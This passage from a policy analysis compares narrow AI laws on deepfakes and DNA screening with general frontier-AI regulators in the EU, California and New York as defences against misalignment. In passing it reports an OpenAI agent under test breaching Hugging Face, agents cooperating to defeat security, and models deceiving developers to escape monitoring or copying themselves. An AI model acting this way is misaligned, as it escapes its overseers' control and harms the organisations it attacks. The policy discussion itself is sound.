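The power over chatbots may matter more in the long run. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), ministers can bring unregulated AI services under the Online Safety Act through regulations, which need Parliament's approval but not a new Act. These regulations can require providers to deal with illegal AI-generated content, give Ofcom powers to demand information and enforce the rules, and cover foreign companies whose services pose a serious risk to people in Britain. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected to giving ministers such wide powers.

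Ministers can use this power only to reduce harm to British users from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or assist certain serious crimes. The July breach at Hugging Face would probably fall outside the power. The OpenAI agent was still being tested, so it was not a service with British users, and apparently nobody was using it to commit a crime. Parliament would have to add a third purpose to cover loss of control.

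This is still a case of broadening, because Ofcom's mandate is likely to extend from what people share with each other to what a model generates for one person. The government has been much slower to use the power than it was to obtain it. It began consulting on the details on 8 December 2026, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), and the consultation lasts seven weeks. The regulations will arrive more than a year after the scandal and, if ministers move quickly, about three and a half years after the original Act.

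### General laws reach further into the model

The inquiries that look most closely at Grok's design rely on laws that were not written for deepfakes. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into Grok's development and deployment. It is examining whether xAI and X used personal data lawfully and whether they built in safeguards against harmful images. Data protection law applies because the images show real people. It would be much less useful against a model that broke into a network without using anyone's personal data.

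In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Chen reports in *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (2026) that the states rely on their consumer protection laws. They claim the company misled people about the safety of its products and deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. The lawsuits also allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). These are allegations, and the company says it takes protecting children seriously.

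If the states win, the principle could extend well beyond deepfakes. A developer might face the same kind of claim if it assured customers that its agents could not act outside their instructions when its own tests showed that they did. The FTC has a similar general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, and enforces the Take It Down Act as an addition to that power. As with the CDC, the parent agency's older authority may be more useful for new dangers than the narrow programme. This somewhat supports Thierer's advice to enforce existing laws before creating new bodies.

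However, a consumer protection case usually begins after a product is on sale, and someone has to prove that the company's claims were false. That requires evidence about the model, which a lawyer at a consumer agency would have trouble gathering alone. Consumer protection law would also do little about a dangerous model that a company used only internally and never advertised.

American attempts to regulate image tools directly also face free-speech objections. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick argues in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) that the apps deserve contempt but that the law is far too broad and violates the constitutional right to free speech. If courts agree, deepfakes are a worse starting point than their unpopularity suggests, because a law against the tools also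 restricts what people can express. A requirement to test a model's hacking ability is probably less exposed to that objection.

Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported in May that changes to the EU's AI Act would ban nudifier apps from December 2026. If so, EU legislators added a rule on a narrow hazard to an existing general law, which is the reverse of the narrow-first strategy and presumably easier.

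| Measure | What it can reach | Power over the model itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act's removal duty | Images on platforms | No |
| Ofcom's investigation of X | Illegal content, and the risks that Grok adds to X | Indirect |
| British data protection inquiry | How xAI and X built and used Grok | Yes, where personal data are involved |
| Oregon and Virginia lawsuits | Safety claims and weak safeguards | Possibly, if the states win |
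| British ban on nudification tools | Makers and suppliers of the tools | Yes, for this use |
| British power over chatbots | Illegal content and crime involving AI services | Likely, once regulations exist |

### What ControlAI took from its deepfake campaign

Campaigners can also build on a narrow success, even if no institution does. ControlAI campaigned on deepfakes before it campaigned on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and Alfour says the deepfake campaign helped get ControlAI's funding going.

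The deepfake campaign may have helped to build an organisation with the resources to run a larger campaign. This would be a transfer of capacity, though of a different kind from an agency's staff taking on a new hazard. It is harder to say whether legislators' support carried over, because it is unclear whether the 112 British lawmakers who backed the later campaign first came to know ControlAI through deepfakes. Finding out would require comparing the two campaigns' lists of supporters and asking the people on both what had persuaded them.

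The sequence also fits an explanation less favourable to narrow-first. If lawmakers were willing to hear about extinction all along, as Alfour suggests, the deepfake campaign mainly helped the group raise money, and a donor who funded the larger campaign from the start could have saved the group some time.

The later campaign did not need a deepfake regulator either. ControlAI could change its focus as soon as its leaders decided to, while Ofcom needed an Act of Parliament to move from social networks to chatbots, so advocates can't assume a public body will broaden as easily as a campaign group did.

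### Checking orders for DNA

Gene synthesis means making DNA to order. A customer sends a company a sequence, written as a string of letters, and the company builds the molecule. Screening is meant to catch dangerous orders before they ship. The company compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and a close match is a reason to hold the order and investigate.

AI increases the risk in two ways. A chatbot that could explain which sequence to order and what to do with it would let people with little training attempt work that used to require experts. AI models that design biological sequences could also produce a harmful one that doesn't closely resemble anything in the database. The AI-designed viruses of 2025 infect only bacteria, but they make this more plausible.

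Screening therefore has the same weakness as the select agent rules. The National Research Council's proposed "yellow flag" database would partly address this, but it would not help with a sequence whose effects nobody has studied.

The US government introduced a gene-synthesis screening framework in 2024. Less than a year and a half later, a May 2025 order called for officials to revise it, and in 2026 members of Congress introduced bills on screening. So a policy can be back under review before anyone has had much time to build on it. Even if the revision improves the framework, that is a problem for the narrow-first strategy, which depends on early institutions surviving.

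A gene-synthesis screening scheme, whoever runs it, would naturally cover the companies that sell DNA and the customers who buy it. An AI developer may be neither, so a rule requiring every DNA company to screen its orders, however strict, would not give the government the right to examine an AI model.

A screening body could still acquire an interest in AI models by spillover. Its staff would need to know what kinds of sequence AI can design to tell whether their database was still working. The obvious partners are the British and American AI testing offices, which already look at biological misuse. The testers could warn screeners about sequences that current checks miss, and the screeners could help testers decide which results are worrying. But this cooperation would be about the sequences a model can design and wouldn't cover how the model tends to behave.

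### Which parts would help against misalignment

The three arrangements compare as follows. The entries for DNA screening describe the task itself, because a particular scheme could add other powers.

| | FTC under the Take It Down Act | Ofcom under the Online Safety Act | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | None | As an ordinary user, plus answers to written questions | None |
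| Technical staff | Mainly a job for lawyers and complaint handlers | Researchers who test services from outside | Biologists and people who build matching software |
| Legal powers | Fines for platforms that leave images up | Fines, compulsory information requests, court orders | Over sellers and buyers of DNA, if the rules are binding |
| Contact with AI developers | With some, as owners of platforms | With X and xAI, and more once the regulations are in force | Not needed |

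Ofcom's power to demand information is the part most worth reusing. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute can test for loss of control, but the institute cannot compel a company to cooperate. Ofcom can compel answers, but it has so far examined Grok mainly from the outside. If ministers extended Ofcom's powers to chatbot developers, and Parliament then added loss of control to the permitted purposes, Ofcom could demand a company's internal test results and ask the institute's staff to interpret them. This might be easier than building a new regulator.

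Ofcom announced in June that it was studying AI chatbot services as part of its duties under the Act (*Transparency notice*, 2026). Researchers who learn to test chatbots systematically through this work could apply some of the same habits, such as keeping careful records and repeating a test after the company changes the model, to other risks. They would still need new tests and access to models before release.

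The removal systems are much less useful. A 48-hour deadline works because an image stays in one place, a victim can point to it and the platform can delete it. A model that has copied itself to other computers may have no identifiable victim at first, and nobody may know where all the copies are. The FTC's contacts are not much help either. Several of the 15 companies it contacted build advanced AI, but the employees who handle removal requests are unlikely to be the ones who train models.

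A general AI regulator would inherit little from DNA screening, but screening, unlike deepfake laws, can directly guard against misalignment. A misaligned model trying to produce a pathogen would still need someone to make the DNA, and a company can refuse to make a dangerous sequence without knowing whether the order came from a terrorist, a researcher deceived by a chatbot, or an AI system acting for itself. Screening works only if the company recognises the sequence and the model has no other supplier, and it does nothing about routes to disaster that don't involve biology. Even so, advocates could reasonably support it without expecting the body that runs it to ever take on a broader role.

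## Attempts to start with a general AI body: the EU, California and New York

Deepfake laws and DNA screening do not address most of the danger from misalignment, so this section looks at places where lawmakers sought broad oversight from the start. The European Union got a general regulator with strong powers, but it took more than five years. Legislators in California and New York sought strong laws on several catastrophic risks and got much weaker ones, though both laws explicitly mention loss of control.

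### How a law about uses came to cover models

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and policing. A general-purpose model had no single use, so the draft placed no specific duties on the company that built it.

National governments began adding general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act in 2022, and the release of ChatGPT that November made the original omission obvious. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on companies that build general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn, partly to protect European start-ups, and wanted codes of conduct instead. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties but let companies use a code of practice to show compliance.

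The EU broadened its approach while the law was still a bill, before any agency had habits and jurisdiction to protect. That took about two years, compared with decades for American drug law.

The Act puts its heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has this risk. The term covers serious harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole, so it includes dangers nobody has listed. The code of practice, published in July 2025, lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies that follow the code must also look for other systemic risks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signers. Meta refused to sign,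 but the Act still applies to it.

### What the AI Office can demand, and what it has done

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Since then, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* adds that these powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that the Office can fine companies for refusing a request for information.

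These powers arrived only days after news of the Hugging Face breach (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). The Office made an unimpressive start. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

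The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

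On 11 September a European Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. By early December the Commission appeared not to have taken any of these steps or fined any developer under these rules. It had said beforehand that technical discussions with companies would remain its first choice. Four months is too short to tell whether the Commission is being patient or weak.

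The Act also does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. This gap matters for misalignment, since the OpenAI agent that breached Hugging Face was still being tested. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments postponed the Act's high-risk rules by 16 months, to December 2027, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The same package added the ban on nudifier apps, which is now in force.

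The rules about particular uses, which were in the original draft, are late, while the rules for general-purpose models took effect on time. One reason may be that national authorities have to enforce most of the high-risk rules, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was. The AI Office, by contrast, deals directly with a few developers. For AI, broad rules for a few companies may be easier to administer than specific rules for thousands.

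### California's veto and the law that followed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to a later summary by the California Legislature, the bill would have required companies building frontier models to write safety plans before training, be able to shut a model down, assess its risks, and have outside auditors check their safeguards. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

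The California bill originally called for a new Frontier Model Division to enforce its rules. Legislators gave enforcement to a Board of Frontier Models before a committee vote, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to issue regulations every year, with the board's approval, including updates to the definition of a covered model. The law's coverage could therefore have grown without a new vote in the legislature.

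Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He feared that it would give the public a "false sense of security", which applies the crowding-out argument to a broad law. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

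Newsom also said he had signed over a dozen AI bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the other AI bills he signed mainly concerned deepfakes and digital likenesses. The same governor therefore accepted narrow measures and rejected a general one within a month, which is some of the best direct evidence for the first link in the narrow-first chain. But most of those measures were rules about content, so they are weaker evidence of how easy it is to create a narrow institution.

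On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to work out an alternative. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature, which would protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July he drew on the report to add safety disclosure requirements for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

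Legislators then narrowed the bill again, which Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes to lobbying by the technology industry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the result "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists the late cuts. Legislators dropped the independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

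His stated reasons for the veto do not explain this outcome very well. SB 53 also selects models by computing power, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it concentrates on the largest companies even more than SB 1047 did. The two bills differed more in how much they required of those companies.

California's SB 53 covers several hazards. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Unlike the federal hacking tests, SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage these risks and, normally every three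 months, to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

### A danger the law named but did not catch

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI breach, which Wiener called a mistake. This is seemingly because the law counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach apparently caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. One of the late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm.

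California reacted faster than Congress. In September 2026 Newsom signed laws on independent organisations and auditors that check AI models. On 18 September he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI, and agents working together to defeat companies' security. According to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026), the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including its "kill switch". In it, he asked experts to consider a kill switch but did not yet require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

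Their recommendations came out in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations would have the state set safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

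None of this is law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. But the debate in California is now mainly about what powers an AI body should have. Loss of control is already on the list of hazards, so advocates don't have to persuade legislators to add it. The American food and drug law of 1906 also combined wide coverage with weak powers.

### New York gets a weaker law and a new office

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to change it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that her version cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The December text also required a yearly independent audit, according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency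 Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That requirement does not appear in DWT's summary of the final version, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Some of the changes added to the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original bill would have left oversight to the attorney general. The final one creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. DWT says the office can write the rules it needs to carry out the Act, which California's agency mostly cannot. Large developers will pay the office's running costs, so it should depend less on yearly budgets. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. From 2028, the department will also report every year on what it has learned and recommend changes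 to the law.

New York therefore ended up with weaker penalties and a stronger institution. The department has regulated cybersecurity at financial companies for almost a decade, so the office can draw on some of its parent's experience, as the CDC did. But the final Act copies California's definition of an incident, which would probably not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face breach. The office can write rules under the Act, but presumably cannot change the Act's definitions.

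The state senate passed the amendments 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828* (2026), and they take effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law.

### Speed, money and powers

The table compares these bodies with two narrower American programmes. It shows the time from the first bill or public alarm to when the main duties or tests began, or are due to begin.

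| | Hazards | Time taken | Staff and money | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office's model rules | Any systemic risk | 5 years 3 months | About 140 staff planned in 2024, for all its work | Recall of a model, or 3% of turnover |
| California, counting from SB 1047 | Several catastrophic risks | 1 year 11 months | 8 staff and $2 million a year, estimated for an earlier draft | $1 million fine |
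| New York's office | Several catastrophic risks | 1 year 10 months | Fees from large developers | $3 million fine |
| FTC, Take It Down Act | Intimate images | 1 year 11 months | No separate figure | $53,088 per violation |
| US hacking tests | Hacking | About 4 months | No new money | None in the order |

California's figures, from the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), are the Justice Department's estimates of what it would need. The final law sent incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. A full regulator would cost more, since the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) put a proposed California commission on frontier AI companies at tens of millions of dollars a year, closer to the budget of Britain's institute.

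The narrow law on removing nonconsensual images took as long as the two broader state laws, even though hardly anyone defends such images. The hacking tests were much faster because a president ordered them and companies could decline. In this small group, the need for a legislature to agree to binding duties affected the time taken more than the number of hazards did.

### Did the broad demand fail?

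California's experience can be read as a defeat for the general-first strategy. Advocates asked for a board, audits and a ban on dangerous releases, but got disclosure rules that missed the first serious incident. After the veto, Wiener complained that AI companies faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

The other reading is that SB 1047 changed what seemed moderate. Newsom convened his experts on the day he vetoed it, and their report became the basis of SB 53. Anthropic supported SB 53, and the Senate passed it 37–0 before its final amendments. The bill, which names several catastrophic risks, then became law although no narrow AI body had come before it. Wiener also proposed both bills, and the small "door-in-the-face" effect in psychology experiments requires the same person to make both requests.

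The two readings differ only over what California would have done if nobody had introduced SB 1047. The second seems somewhat more likely so far, because it is hard to see why Newsom would have commissioned a report on frontier models that September if he had not had a bill to sign or veto. However, AI improved a great deal between the two bills, and rising concern might have produced something like SB 53 anyway.

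Records from the governor's office could help to settle this, if they show whether his staff were planning a frontier law before February 2024. Interviews with companies that fought SB 1047 could also help. If they softened their opposition to SB 53 because they feared the stronger bill would return, the broad demand helped SB 53 pass. The most useful comparison would be between states where someone had introduced a strong bill and states where nobody had. If both groups pass frontier laws equally often, the bargaining explanation loses most of its support. Illinois alone can't settle the question, because its legislators could have followed California and New York.

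The answer affects the earlier example, which gave the direct route a 10 per cent chance of success and nothing if it failed. Suppose instead that half of failed campaigns leave a weak law with wide coverage, and that one in five of those laws later gains real powers. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented. They raise the direct route's chance of success to 19 per cent (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 × 0.2). If a stuck narrow body still halves that chance, the break-even chance of widening roughly doubles, from 6.6 to 13 per cent.

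### Whether the state laws will last

The federal government is the main threat to the state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation in President Trump's spending package, Government Technology reported, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, including those on AI development. The law firm DWT considers the New York and California laws prime targets.

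The president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the threat depends on courts or Congress acting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states have kept passing AI laws regardless. The December order told officials not to propose overriding state child-safety laws, so a state law against deepfakes of children is safer than one on catastrophic risk. This gives narrow measures an advantage at the survival stage.

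An override could also carry the broader rules to the federal level. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls the California, New York and Illinois laws building blocks for a national system. The California and New York laws also let their state agencies accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of their own. Advocates would lose little and gain a national law if Congress copied the state duties, but if it only removed them, New York's office might lose its role before it had received many reports.
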